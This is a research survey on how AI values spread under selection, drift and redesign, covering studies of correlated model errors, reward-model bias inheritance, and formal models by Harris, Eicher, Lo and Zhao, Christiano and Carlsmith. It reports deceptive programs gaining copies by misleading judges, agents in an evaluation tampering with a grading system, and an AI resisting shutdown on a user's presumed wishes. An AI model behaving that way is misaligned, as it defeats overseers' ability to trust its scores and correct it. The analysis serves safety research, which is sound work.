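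Even models from different companies may not be fully independent of each other. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second set of questions, with 71 models, the figures were 60% and 33%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. Pairs of accurate models also agreed more, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events.

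These figures probably exaggerate how much the models have in common. A forecasting error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models, so even forecasters who worked separately would have positively correlated errors. Random guessing also understates how often independent models would agree on multiple-choice questions, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others to anyone. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) argues more generally that the amount of excess agreement depends on how independence is defined and on which models and questions are compared. Agreement in mistakes is also at best an indirect sign of agreement in values. The studies give no usable figure for N, but together with the family sizes they make an N in the thousands hard to defend. If N is nearer ten, competition can be relied on to remove only those values that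 reduce their holders' number of successors by well over 10%.

### A race with one winner

Drift takes many generations to make one value universal, but a race that one developer wins outright can do it in a single step. Suppose five developers are equally well placed to build the system that displaces all others. One has instilled value A and the other four value B. If A has no effect on who wins, it has a 20% chance of becoming universal and an 80% chance of disappearing. Its expected share after the race is 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 0%, or 20%, the same as before.

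Values are therefore neutral before the race, even though every agent will hold the same one after it. Neutrality constrains only the average over possible outcomes, and any single outcome can differ from that average. An expected share of 20% for value A may mean that a fifth of all agents will certainly hold A, or that there is a 20% chance all of them will. Someone who mainly wants A to survive somewhere should much prefer the first.

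If some developers are more likely to win than others, A's chance of prevailing is the sum of the winning chances of the developers that instil it. Even if A is not useful, its supporters can raise that chance by helping the developer that already instils it, or by persuading a second developer to adopt it, which in the example raises the chance from 20% to 40%.

The outcome of a single race would be weak evidence of whether A had helped. If A reduced its developer's chance of winning from 20% to 15%, it would take several hundred independent races to detect the reduction reliably.

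Kimura complained that some of his colleagues accepted that a few founders could shape a species by chance but denied that drift mattered in large populations. He compared this to explaining deep valleys by a great flood while refusing to believe in erosion. For AI, founder effects may matter more than gradual drift, because a handful of developers could determine which values prevail within one product cycle, while drift among thousands of lineages would take centuries to do so.

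### How long the founders' values last

Founders matter in the long run only if their descendants keep the founders' values through later training. The most direct evidence is in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026). A reward model scores another model's answers during training, so that the other model learns to produce answers people prefer. Developers usually make a reward model by further training an existing language model on pairs of answers, each marked with the one people preferred.

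Christian and colleagues tested ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and some on Google's Gemma. Each model scored every word in its vocabulary as an answer to 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", while Gemma-based models gave them to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The underlying language models showed the same difference before any training on human preferences.

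To rule out differences in later training, Christian and colleagues built their own reward models from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, using identical data and settings. The gap between the two narrowed at first but stopped closing about a third of the way through training. More data made it much smaller, and offsetting it seemed to require around 100,000 preference pairs. Reward models built on Qwen, which leaned even further towards relationships than Gemma's, still differed from the other two after training on that many pairs. Another research group's Llama and Gemma reward models remained clearly different after more than 630,000 pairs, though that group's training method was designed to preserve the original model's abilities and may have preserved its biases as well.

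This is a founder effect in something close to values. It does not prove that agents inherit their goals, because scoring single words is a narrow test and a reward model does not act. But a model trained to earn high scores from a biased scorer will tend to pick up the bias. Qwen's popularity therefore matters beyond market share. By mid-2025, according to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*, more than 113,000 models used Qwen as a base, compared with 27,000 for Llama. The article emphasises that Qwen comes in many sizes, covers many tasks and receives frequent updates. If developers choose it for those reasons, its leaning towards relationships has spread by hitch-hiking on those features.

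### What designers change

Transmission bias adds up over the generations. Suppose that in each generation designers remove A from 5% of the successors of A's holders. After t generations A's share is

p(t) = p(0) × 0.95^t.

A share of 30% falls to 18% after ten generations and halves in about 14, without any selection.

Usually some designers will also add A to successors of agents that lacked it. Let a be the fraction of successors that lose A and b the fraction that gain it. Then

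p(t + 1) = (1 − a) × p(t) + b × (1 − p(t)),

and the share settles where gains and losses balance, at

p* = b / (a + b).

With a = 5% and b = 1%, the equilibrium is one sixth, or about 17%. Steady redesign eventually brings the population there whether all or none of the founders held A, so their influence disappears in the long run. The speed depends on the sum a + b, because the distance from equilibrium is multiplied by (1 − a − b) each generation. At these rates, it halves in about 11 generations. If both rates were ten times lower, the equilibrium would be the same, but halving the distance would take 115 generations, and the founders would still matter for most practical purposes.

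The equilibrium is an average, and a small population can stay far from it. With a thousand lineages, A's share would usually stay within a few percentage points of 17%. With only ten lineages, drift would repeatedly eliminate A, and it would take about ten generations, on average, for some designer to reintroduce it.

Redesigning models is different from choosing which ones to copy, although the same people often do both. *Darwin's LLMs*, by bturtel, describes developers who pick models for their size, speed and capabilities as agents of natural selection. That is correct in the terms used here, because their choices determine how many successors each model leaves. Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine* likens such choices to domestication. A company that picks one vendor's model over another's is exercising selection, and if it then fine-tunes the model to be more deferential, it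 is introducing transmission bias. A rule about purchasing would influence the selection, while a rule about training would influence the transmission bias.

Whether a change in values counts as selection or transmission also depends on which models count as members of the population. A laboratory may train ten candidate versions of its next model and release the one whose behaviour it likes best. This is selection if every candidate counts, but transmission if only released models count, because the change is then a difference between the new model and its parent. Both descriptions give the same final distribution of values, but anyone who mixes them will count the change twice or miss it.

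### Evidence from model family trees

Family trees of models on Hugging Face show how strong transmission bias can be. People who upload a fine-tuned model can name its parent in a tag, and Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg used these tags to link models into trees, some nearly 40 generations deep. They treated each model's metadata as its DNA and measured how many terms two models shared, giving more weight to rare terms. They also counted how often a child differed from its parent in a given trait.

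Among 320,065 parent–child pairs of models, the licence changed in 15%, and the task the model performs, such as translation or text generation, changed in 23%. If a value changed as often as a licence and never changed back, just over half of a model's descendants would still hold it after four generations.

Laufer and colleagues tested how consistent the direction of change was by looking for an order of the 20 most common licences in which changes would run mostly one way. If changes were random, the best order would fit only about half of them. Their order fits 84% of individual changes and the prevailing direction in 132 of 140 pairs of licences. Models tended to move from restrictive commercial licences to permissive ones, sometimes in apparent violation of the original terms. A similar order for tasks fits 95% of changes. Models that began with many languages tended to end up listing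 only English.

Laufer and colleagues call these one-way changes "drift", but in this report's terms they are transmission bias, because drift in Wright and Kimura's sense has no direction. Each figure compares a child model with its own parent, so the changes arose because people altered the trait as they made the copy, not because models with permissive licences attracted more fine-tuning.

It is uncertain how far this applies to values. Changing a licence takes a few keystrokes, whereas Christian and colleagues needed about 100,000 preference pairs to offset one inherited leaning. Values that nobody tries to change may well be more stable than licences. The trees also contain only the links that uploaders recorded, and two sizes of the same Qwen model appear as founders of separate families, so counting families on Hugging Face would overstate the number of independent lineages.

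### Design choices that move together

The formulas for redesign treat each successor as a separate case, but many designers respond to the same influences, such as shared tools. About 30% of the derived models on Hugging Face have documentation labeled as automatically generated, which suggests that the fine-tuning software wrote part of it. Shared tools may help to explain why models with the same parent resemble each other more than they resemble the parent.

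Training data is another shared influence. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* suggests that large models make similar errors partly because they all learn from much of the public internet and because developers train them on human feedback in similar ways. Many different models can be equally accurate and still disagree about individual cases, but *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) observes that ordinary training often fails to produce this diversity unless someone aims for it.

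Models can also learn from one another. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (Kovač, Perez and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when later models train on text written by earlier ones, which can move successive models away from the original human data. bturtel describes an experiment in which a model that was fond of owls passed that preference to another model through training data that consisted only of numbers. A developer could therefore acquire a trait from someone else's model without noticing, at least when the two models are closely related. Developers may also deliberately copy a successful rival's published rules of conduct or adopt a specification written by a regulator or an industry body.

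Correlated redesign has the same average effect as independent redesign, but it makes extreme outcomes much more likely. Suppose ten developers all instil A, and each has a 10% chance of dropping it in the next generation. On average, one developer drops A, whether or not the decisions are correlated. If the developers decide independently, the chance that all ten drop A at once is one in ten billion. If they all follow a common specification, that chance is 10%, because they all drop A whenever the specification does.

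## What do formal models of evolving AI populations predict?

The proof of neutrality assumes that successors inherit values faithfully, and the formulas for redesign assume fixed rates of change. Both assumptions may not hold once AI systems design their own successors, because one round of redesign could produce a system that has little in common with its parent. Harris's theory of self-designing AIs drops both assumptions. Jonathan Eicher instead simulates a population in which models reproduce according to their scores on an imperfect test.

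### Programs that design their successors

Harris arranges all possible programs in a tree. The branches below a program lead to the successors it might design, each with some probability. A program never reappears further down the tree, because Harris expects designs to keep growing more complex. People control a program's fitness but not which successors it designs. Fitness in this model is the amount of computing power people give to the program's descendants. They might base that amount on how well the program does its work, or on their own impression of it.

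Since successors can differ so much from their parents, a program's own fitness is a poor guide to its long-run success. Suppose program X has fitness 3 but all its descendants have fitness 1, while program Y has fitness 1 and all its descendants have fitness 1.5. Starting from one copy, X's line has three copies in every later generation. Y's line has 1, 1.5, 2.25 and then 3.375, so it overtakes X's in the fourth generation and keeps growing. Harris measures this potential with the lineage exponent. If Z(s) is the size of a program's line after s generations, the exponent is

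g = lim Z(s)^(1/s) as s → ∞,

which is the line's average growth factor per generation in the long run. It is 1 for X and 1.5 for Y.

A descendant's exponent cannot be higher than its ancestor's, because the ancestor's line includes the descendant's entire line. It can be lower, and a branch whose exponent falls below the original program's shrinks to a negligible share of the population. In one of Harris's examples, every program has two equally likely successors, one fitter than itself and one less fit, and the size of the change halves each generation. The first program has fitness 1. Its better successor has fitness 1.5, and that successor's line can approach 2. The worse successor has fitness 0.5, and none of its descendants can reach 1. In the long run, only programs reached by taking the better successor at every step have descendants that make up a noticeable share of the population.

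If each generation has a single program with the highest exponent, all programs in the distant future will descend from it. Whatever values it passes on will spread because it is good at designing successors, an ability that may be unrelated to how well it performs any other task.

### When fitness rises and when it doesn't

Mean fitness cannot fall in a model without mutation, but in Harris's tree it can fall, even to zero. In the simplest case, the tree has no branches because each program designs exactly one successor. There are then no alternatives to select among, so fitness can follow any sequence. Harris finds it odd that a capable AI would design worse successors, but he notes that a temporary loss of fitness might be a necessary step towards a much better design.

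Collapse is prevented if every program has at least some fixed probability, η, of designing a successor no less fit than itself. The geometric mean of fitness over many generations is then at least η × f*, where f* is the upper limit of the fitness that programs in the tree can reach. This guarantee is weak, because the floor can be low (0.2 if η is 10% and f* is 2) and mean fitness can oscillate forever.

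Harris gets a much stronger result by assuming what he calls η-locking, which means that every program has a probability of at least η of producing a locked copy. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original, and its only successors are more copies of itself. If f* is finite, mean fitness then converges to f*, and almost every running program ends up with fitness close to f*. Suppose η is 5% and f* is 2. Unlocked programs lose at least 5% of their successors to locked lines in each generation, so their numbers grow by a factor of at most 1.9 per generation. A locked line with fitness 1.99 grows faster, and its size relative to theirs increases about a hundredfold in 100 generations. Fitter locked lines displace less fit ones in the same way.

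Eventually, nearly all running programs are locked copies, so redesign contributes less and less to changes in values. This happens only if developers keep old versions running beside new ones and each version's fitness stays constant, which excludes markets where customers' needs change.

### Human utility

People may misjudge how much good a program does, so Harris treats a program's utility to humans as separate from its fitness. He writes μ(f) for the average utility of programs with fitness f, and assumes that the contributions of different programs add up. The population's expected utility converges to μ(f*) if η-locking holds, f* is finite, and μ is continuous all the way up to f*.

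That final value need not be high. For example, if μ(f) = f × (2 − f) and f* is 2, utility rises with fitness until fitness reaches 1, then falls to zero at f*, where the population settles.

The theorem also assumes a limit on how bad a catastrophe can be. Harris gives the example of U = log f, under which a program with zero fitness has a utility of minus infinity. Even if fitness converges to its maximum, a small remaining chance of such a program keeps expected utility at minus infinity.

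Unlimited fitness causes a different problem. Suppose each program in a sequence is vastly fitter than the one before, and that 10% of its successors are locked copies, 1% are the next improvement and 89% are failures with zero fitness. The newest program's successors vastly outnumber everything that came before, so failures make up almost 89% of the population in every generation while mean fitness grows without limit. There is then no basis for expecting utility to converge, and if the failures are dangerous as well as useless, the average program could be harmful indefinitely.

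Harris does not work out the case in which utility is unrelated to fitness, but the answer can be inferred from his definitions. Here "unrelated" means that μ(f) equals the same finite number, m, at every level of fitness. Expected utility then equals m in every generation, because the average of a constant is that constant whatever the mix of fitness levels in the population. This holds even without the locking and bounded fitness that the theorem assumes.

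This theorem resembles the earlier proof of neutrality, but it assumes that μ(f) = m for every program that AIs might ever design, rather than assuming faithful inheritance. This rules out transmission bias. If AIs gradually dropped concern for people from the successors they designed, average utility would depend on the generation as well as on fitness, and the theorem would no longer apply.

As with neutrality, zero correlation would not be enough. If utility peaked at middling fitness, its correlation with fitness could start at zero, but average utility would still fall as nearly all programs approached maximum fitness.

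The result also applies only to expected utility. If copies of one program take over, the actual outcome can be far from the average, as in the race with one winner.

### When deception earns copies

Harris's last result covers programs that can mislead the people who judge them. Each program has a capability c and a deception strategy d, and its fitness is the sum f_C(c) + f_D(d). Deceptive and honest programs are equally likely to design a capable successor. Under locking with bounded fitness, the contributions of capability and deception both converge to their maximum. If capability can contribute up to 10 and deception up to 2, only programs that maximise both reach a fitness of 12. Their line outgrows a line of equally capable honest programs by 20% per generation, or about sixfold over ten generations.

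Designing capability and values independently therefore does not stop a disposition that directly earns copies from spreading. If the two contribute additively to fitness, selection also makes them statistically dependent within the population. For example, in a population of four equally common types, capability might contribute 1 or 3 to fitness and deception 0 or 2, giving fitnesses of 1, 3, 3 and 5. After one round of selection, before any redesign, deceptive programs have grown from half of the population to two thirds. They make up 75% of the less capable programs but only 62.5% of the more capable ones. An observer could conclude that capability goes with honesty, even though selection has made both groups more deceptive.

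To avoid this, Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective measures, such as performance on a well-defined computing task. He accepts that programs might still score well without doing the intended work, but he expects that selection would no longer favour deceiving people. However, *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites a capability evaluation at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the grading system. These skills might also work on human judges.

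### Selection by an imperfect test

In *Evolution of Alignment and Values*, Jonathan Eicher describes each model as a collection of beliefs. Each belief has an alignment signal, its effect on the model's score in an alignment test, and a true value, its effect on the world. The correlation between the two is ρ. A belief is deceptive if its signal is positive and its true value is negative.

The standard set-up has 3,000 possible beliefs and 300 models that hold 50 beliefs each. The models take a test of 100 questions, each of which activates a random tenth of the beliefs, and a model's score is roughly the average signal of the beliefs it holds. A model's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to e^(β × score), where β, the selection pressure, is usually 5. Successors are exact copies of their parents. Each setting has 50 runs of 100 generations.

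At ρ = 0, the final true value averaged −0.028, with a standard deviation of 0.120 across runs. At ρ = 1, it averaged 0.398, with a standard deviation of 0.057. Both averages are close to the expected values. Without mutation, selection is limited to the 300 founders. Signals have a standard deviation of 1, so the average of 50 random signals has a standard deviation of 1/√50, or 0.14, and the best of 300 such averages is typically about 0.41. At ρ = 1, signal and true value are identical, so the final true value should be about 0.41. For other correlations, it should be about ρ × 0.41.

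With 50 runs, the average at ρ = 0 has a standard error of about 0.017, so −0.028 is not clearly different from zero, but individual runs ended well above or below zero. The spread across runs, 0.120, is nearly as large as the spread among single founders, which suggests that the descendants of one or a few founders took over in each run. Selection on the score was strong throughout, but the final true value was a founder effect, meaning that it depended on which founders left descendants.

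At ρ = 0, the expected change in average true value is zero, because the selection term of the Price equation depends on the covariance between score and true value, which is zero. Harmful beliefs with good scores still spread. If the average signal in the winning lineage is 0.41, about 66% of its beliefs have a positive signal, up from 50% at the start, and about half of those are harmful.

| Kind of belief | Share at the start | Expected share after selection |
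|---|---|---|
| Useful, positive signal | 25% | 33% |
| Harmful, positive signal (deceptive) | 25% | 33% |
| Useful, negative signal | 25% | 17% |
| Harmful, negative signal | 25% | 17% |

Useful and harmful beliefs with good scores spread equally, so their effects on the average cancel. But the average is a poor measure of the danger if a single harmful belief can do damage that no number of useful ones can offset. Better tests reduce the danger only gradually. The initial share of deceptive beliefs is 1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/(2π), which is 17% at ρ = 0.5 and still 10% at ρ = 0.8.

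In another version, beliefs come in three clusters. Benign beliefs average 0.7 for both signal and true value, neutral ones average 0.2 and 0.1, and deceptive ones average 0.7 and −0.7, so selection on the score cannot separate deceptive beliefs from benign ones. When the deceptive cluster started at 10% of beliefs, deceptive beliefs ended at 31.8%, with a standard deviation of 6.3 percentage points. Most of this increase, which Eicher calls troubling, comes from a change of measure. The starting figure counts members of one cluster, while the final figure counts every belief with a positive signal and a negative true value, including many from the neutral cluster. By the second measure, the published settings imply that about 30% of beliefs were deceptive at the start. When the deceptive cluster started at 50%, the share by that measure rose from about 52% to 55%.

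Mutation gives selection more variation to act on. In these runs, each belief had a 1% chance of being swapped for a random one from the pool. At the strongest selection pressure, the final test score was 0.962 with mutation and 0.698 without it. The models' true value did not rise with their test scores. With mutation, it was −0.058 at the weakest pressure and −0.083 at the strongest.

Improving the test had mixed effects. Adding questions about common deceptive beliefs lowered average true value by 0.060. Gradually raising the correlation between signal and true value reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points, but it also lowered scores by 0.101, and the 0.048 gain in true value was not quite statistically significant. Both changes together, with mutation added, raised true value by 0.122 and cut the deceptive share by 8.7 points without a significant loss in scores. The measures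 may reinforce each other, but the combined version in *Evolution of Alignment and Values* also had a different pattern of questions, more frequent updates and a higher target correlation (0.95 instead of 0.9), any of which might explain part of the gain.

The correlation ρ is between a model's test score and its true value, and capability does not appear in the simulation. ρ therefore describes how capability relates to values only if the score that determines reproduction measures capability, as a coding benchmark does, and true value reflects what the model is disposed to pursue. In that case, ρ = 0 would mean that capability and values are independent, because zero correlation implies independence for the bell-shaped distribution in the basic version. If developers instead copy the models that do best on an alignment test, a high ρ means that the test predicts true value well, and capability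 and values could still be related in any way.

### Agents and people that affect one another

Neither Harris nor Eicher makes a model's fitness depend on which other models it meets. Harris also leaves out communication, coalitions and programs that borrow each other's code. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) includes one kind of interaction, trade, and makes a type's fitness depend on the outcomes of its trades with the other types in the population.

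When agents interact, their values can affect their success even if they are equally capable. Suppose a trade succeeds whenever both agents hold the same value and fails otherwise. If 30% of agents hold value A, the rest hold B, and they meet at random, A agents succeed in 30% of their meetings and B agents in 70%. If each agent leaves successors in proportion to its successful trades, A's share falls to 16% after one round and 3% after two. Had A started with 70%, B would have declined just as fast. The founding population therefore determines both the starting share of each value and which value selection favours.

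People can respond to AI behaviour too. In Lo and Zhao's model, an AI instance either serves people, which takes a fraction c of the resources it could use for replication, or uses all of those resources to replicate. In each generation, with probability p, a failure hits all instances at once, and people may then help to restore them. If people restore helpful and selfish instances alike, selection never favours helpfulness, because all lineages benefit from a thriving human population but only the helpful ones give up resources to support it. If people restore only the helpful ones, offer no other reward, and AIs cannot restore themselves, the fastest-growing lineage is helpful in a proportion p/c of cases, up to a maximum of 1. If failures occur in 5% of generations and helping takes 10% of an instance's resources, that proportion is one half.

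Helpfulness survives here because it protects lineages against failures. It becomes less common in normal generations, but a lineage without it would die out at the first failure. Long-run growth depends on the geometric mean of growth across generations, as with Harris's lineage exponent, which complicates the idea of neutrality. Suppose agents with value A always leave 1.5 successors, while all agents with B leave 1 in bad generations and 2 in good ones, which are equally common. Both average 1.5, but B's numbers grow by a factor of only about √2, or 1.41, per generation. If they started equal, A would typically be more than 300 times as common as B after 100 generations. A test of neutrality that averaged successors over many generations would miss this difference.

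Helpfulness that depends on human control can disappear once that control ends. Lo and Zhao calculate that if people no longer favour helpful instances at all, failures are rare, and helping lowers fitness by 5%, the ratio of fully helpful to selfish instances falls to about 8% of its initial value after 50 AI generations. Change was slower in simulations where people still favoured helpful instances to some degree, with median times to approach the long-run mix ranging from 600 to 2,200 AI generations. These are theoretical cases, since nobody has good estimates of the parameters. The model also covers only behaviour, so two agents that help equally often have the same fitness, whatever they pursue for its own sake.

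## Would competent agents with different goals compete equally well?

The strongest argument for neutrality is that competent agents with different long-term goals have good reason to behave alike while they compete. The argument has four premises.

1. Money, energy and computing power are useful for almost any long-term goal, as Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis implies.
2. Competent agents recognise this and give priority to acquiring resources.
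3. A strategy for acquiring resources works equally well whatever the resources are ultimately for.
4. Agents can put off spending on their final goals until it no longer costs them ground to rivals.

If all four are true, an agent's fitness, measured as the growth of its resources, depends on its capability but not on its values, so w(c, v) = w(c) in the earlier notation. Values could still spread by hitch-hiking on capability.

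### Spending now or later

Bostrom was pessimistic about this kind of competition in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), which predates his paper on orthogonality. In one scenario, uploads (software copies of human minds) replace more and more of their mental functions with standard modules that work better, until the economy is full of complex activity and nobody is conscious. In another, play, art and humour no longer help anyone to succeed, so minds that spend time on them lose ground to minds that only work. Bostrom concluded that, under some conditions, the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy that changed which kinds of mind succeed.

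The minds that lose ground in the second scenario are enjoying themselves during the competition, contrary to premise 4. Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that they could postpone this enjoyment. He imagined two civilisations that spread through space with self-copying probes. One wants to fill the universe with happy lives, and the other wants only to expand. The first can expand at nearly full speed until it reaches the farthest galaxies it can, and only then start creating happy lives.

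Shulman estimated how much this plan would slow a probe. A probe needs a vast store of astronomical and technical data, and an instruction to create happy lives at the end might add a billionth to it. Data storage is a small part of a probe's mass, so the instruction might slow the probe by one part in a trillion. After ten billion light years, it would be a hundredth of a light year behind a probe without the instruction. Even if this estimate is a thousand times too low, the gap would be ten light years, and chance differences in the distances between stars would matter more.

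The expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach, so the race has an end. If it had none, any handicap would eventually be decisive. Shulman also expected error-correcting codes to keep the instruction intact through many rounds of copying. The plan requires patience over billions of years, which is rare in people, but designers might be able to build it into a machine.

### Christiano's assumption

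In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano applied similar reasoning to AI. Suppose unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. Humans might hope that at least 99% of the universe's resources will eventually go to things they like. This would follow if, for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a human group of similar size had an analogous strategy that gained about as much influence. The influence must also be flexible enough for people to decide later how to use it, because they don't yet know what they will want.

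The name "strategy stealing" comes from game theory, where "stealing" a strategy means using one that was available to an opponent. Strategies for acquiring resources are the easiest to steal. If an unaligned AI makes money by trading shares, an aligned AI can trade in the same way and use the profits for different goals.

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail.

| How it could fail | Christiano's assessment |
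|---|---|
| People can build capable AI but can't direct it at their own goals | The most important failure |
| Human values change from one generation to the next | Less worrying than other changes in values |
| Institutions with easily measured aims outperform others | A real problem, but smaller than AI alignment |
| An AI that serves people has to keep them alive | Storing people and reviving them later would work, but most would hate it |
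| Rivals can manipulate the people an AI serves | Perhaps worse than physical danger, because safety would mean avoiding other people |
| Some values are easier to persuade people of | More important than human fragility, because it matters before powerful AI exists |
| A minority can threaten to destroy the world | Uncertain, possibly serious |
| Some agents don't mind risking catastrophe | Probably minor |
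| Agents with simple, explicit goals cooperate more easily | People have adequate ways to pool their influence |
| Influence over simulated civilisations may matter | Strange, but no obvious effect on the assumption |
| People care about things other than long-term influence | Mostly a one-time loss |

The last item can be large. If an AI with 1% of all resources devotes everything to long-term influence and humans devote a tenth of their resources to it, the AI invests 1 unit for every 9.9 human units and ends up with about 9% of the influence. Christiano calls this a one-time advantage, which is correct if people set aside a tenth of their wealth and leave it to grow. If they instead consume most of their returns, they fall further behind every year.

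He concludes that the assumption isn't really true but is close enough to reason with. Twenty-three readers of the post estimated the probability that this judgement is right. Their answers ranged from 5% to 75%, with a median of 28%. These readers were self-selected and may have been thinking of different ways the assumption could fail, so their answers mainly show that it is controversial even among people who follow the subject closely.

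### What the theorem guarantees

The 99% figure rests on a theorem in Jessica Taylor's 2017 post *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. Players divide one unit of influence among themselves. No share is negative, and the rules treat all players alike. Suppose a minority coalition has m players and everyone else belongs to a majority coalition with at least k × m players, where k is a whole number. The majority forms k teams of m players, and each team chooses its actions in the same way as the minority does. By symmetry, each team then expects the same share as the minority. There are k + 1 groups with equal expected shares, so the minority can expect at most 1/(k + 1), and the majority gets at least

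k / (k + 1).

If humans are 99 players and the AI is one, k is 99 and humans can expect at least 99%.

The guarantee is weaker for smaller majorities. Three players out of five can form only one team of two, so they can count on only half of the influence, although they are 60% of the players. A reply to Taylor's post pointed out that this bound can't be improved. For example, suppose that each of five players picks red or blue, and everyone in the larger group pays a dollar, with the smaller group dividing the money equally. If two allies pick different colours, the other three lose at least 50 cents between them, whatever they pick. Adding a dollar to each payoff and dividing by five turns the payoffs into shares of one unit, of which the three players get at most half.

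Minorities have no comparable guarantee. Taylor proves this with a game in which the players who choose the most popular action share everything. If there are a million possible actions, three of five players can secretly agree on one at random, and the other two will almost certainly get nothing. So the theorem would protect humans who began with 99% of the world's resources, but not a small group of human-friendly AIs among many unfriendly ones. Cooperation among people who share a value has the same limitation. Christiano notes that if a minority favours its own members, the majority can do the same, and the minority can't match it because it has fewer potential allies.

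The theorem also assumes that one group can use another's strategy in its own circumstances. Taylor regards this as a major problem, because the best way to gain resources depends on facts such as where an agent is. To be usable by others, a strategy would have to be something like a general method for turning one's situation into a plan. The theorem's players can also only divide the unit of influence, not destroy it. In the real world, someone who controls 1% of resources could threaten everybody else's survival and demand half of everything, while a majority that wants to survive can't credibly make the same threat.

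### Strategies that people can't follow

People may be unable to use some strategies, even if every strategy can in principle be copied. In an exchange below Christiano's post, Wei Dai argued that AI under human control would inherit human mistakes. At the time, Christiano hoped to build AI that served its user's short-term preferences, including the preference to stay in control, rather than pursue its own theory of what the user ultimately wants. Such an AI might be safer, but Dai expected it to lose to an AI that plans freely for the long term. Some strategies may also be too subtle for people to recognise or approve.

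Christiano replied that an aligned AI could search for strategies with the same methods and knowledge as its rival, so it would not have to watch the rival and imitate it. The user could also give it a broader instruction than "start a car company", such as to acquire influence and make sure the user stays in control of that influence.

Dai objected that Christiano used "short-term preferences" narrowly, for things like scheduling an appointment, when arguing that the AI was safe, and much more broadly when arguing that it was competitive. Christiano answered that the narrow examples described a step in training, not the finished system. By "preferences" he usually meant what the user would want after ideal reflection. Dai then pointed out that such an AI might resist a user's attempt to switch it off if it believed that the user would, on reflection, want it to keep running. Christiano accepted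 that designers might want to enforce obedience in such cases anyway, as a precaution.

Christiano's reply deals with the objection about copying, since two chess players can use the same search program without understanding each other's moves, but it doesn't remove the conflict between control and competitiveness. If a person can overrule the AI, that person's errors can make it lose resources. If nobody can, people have to trust that it has understood them correctly. Christiano also worries that people will hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time. Premise 2, that competent agents recognise what helps them, is therefore more plausible for AI systems acting alone than for those that answer to people.

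Dai also questioned whether a one-time loss would be minor. People may neglect the distant future now and regret it after more thought. In that case, giving up influence early could prevent them from creating much of the value they would later want to create.

### Two kinds of alignment tax

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the assumption in his July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?* He distinguishes between labour, the values that direct it, and the things those values concern. When a parent hires a security guard to protect the children, the guard supplies the labour, the parent supplies the values, and the children are what the parent values. Carlsmith expects AI to eventually outcompete human workers in almost every job. Human values could still compete if AI systems worked on people's behalf and let people decide how to use the proceeds.

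An alignment tax is the competitive disadvantage of giving an AI good values. Carlsmith distinguishes the difficulty of directing an AI at a goal from the disadvantage of having that goal. Developers may find it harder to train an AI to promote human welfare than to maximise clicks, because clicks are easy to count. Better alignment methods could eliminate this difficulty. But even a perfectly trained AI that refuses to lie would lose whatever it could have gained by lying.

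The two taxes affect selection differently. If good values are hard to instil, a developer who instils them on a fixed budget gets a less capable agent, so good values become associated with lower capability. If a value forbids a profitable strategy, agents that hold it are less successful than equally capable rivals that don't. Alignment research can remove the first effect but not the second.

### Agents that want only growth

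Competition sometimes leaves every party worse off than they could have been, as when two countries build arsenals that neither wanted. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about avoiding such losses, because everybody gains from an enforceable agreement to stop. He is more worried about values that give their holders an inherent advantage. His main example is a "locust", an agent that wants to grow and consume resources as fast as possible and has no further use for them. Shulman had used the same word for the civilisation that only expands.

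A simple example shows why agreements fail with locusts. Suppose two civilisations have 100 galaxies each, and 40 unclaimed galaxies lie between them. If only one civilisation burns some of its own galaxies as fuel, it arrives first and takes all 40. If both burn or neither does, each gets 20. The table shows how many usable galaxies one civilisation has at the end.

| Who burns galaxies | If it takes 10 galaxies | If it takes 30 galaxies |
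|---|---|---|
| Neither | 120 | 120 |
| Only this civilisation | 130 | 110 |
| Only its rival | 100 | 100 |
| Both | 110 | 90 |

If going faster means burning 10 galaxies, each civilisation does better by burning them whatever the other does, so both end up with 110 instead of 120. A civilisation devoted to happiness and one devoted to paperclips would both benefit from a treaty against burning. A locust would not, because burning galaxies is part of what it wants. The civilisation devoted to happiness does best against a locust by burning 10 galaxies too. It then keeps half of the territory, as Shulman predicted, but ends up with less to use.

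If going faster means burning 30 galaxies, a happy civilisation, which wants to use its galaxies, won't do it, but a locust will, and it takes all 40 unclaimed galaxies. The happy civilisation would have 90 usable galaxies if it kept pace and 100 if it let the locust go ahead, so it gives way, and the locust has claimed 140 galaxies to its 100. Locusts gain ground whenever keeping up with them would burn more resources than it would secure. Shulman replied that wasteful bursts of speed gain less and less as the universe fills up, so locusts have only a limited time to exploit their advantage.

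Much also depends on whether locusts could take territory that others already hold. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum version of Carlsmith's talk thought it about 80% likely that defence has the advantage in space, so that whoever reaches territory first can keep it. This is a guess about weapons that nobody has built. From that figure, the commenter estimated that leaving locusts completely unchecked would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation. The calculation assumes that locusts take everything if attack has the advantage and do no damage if defence does. But good defences would also protect whatever locusts reached first. If that were a tenth of all resources, the expected loss would be 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 28%.

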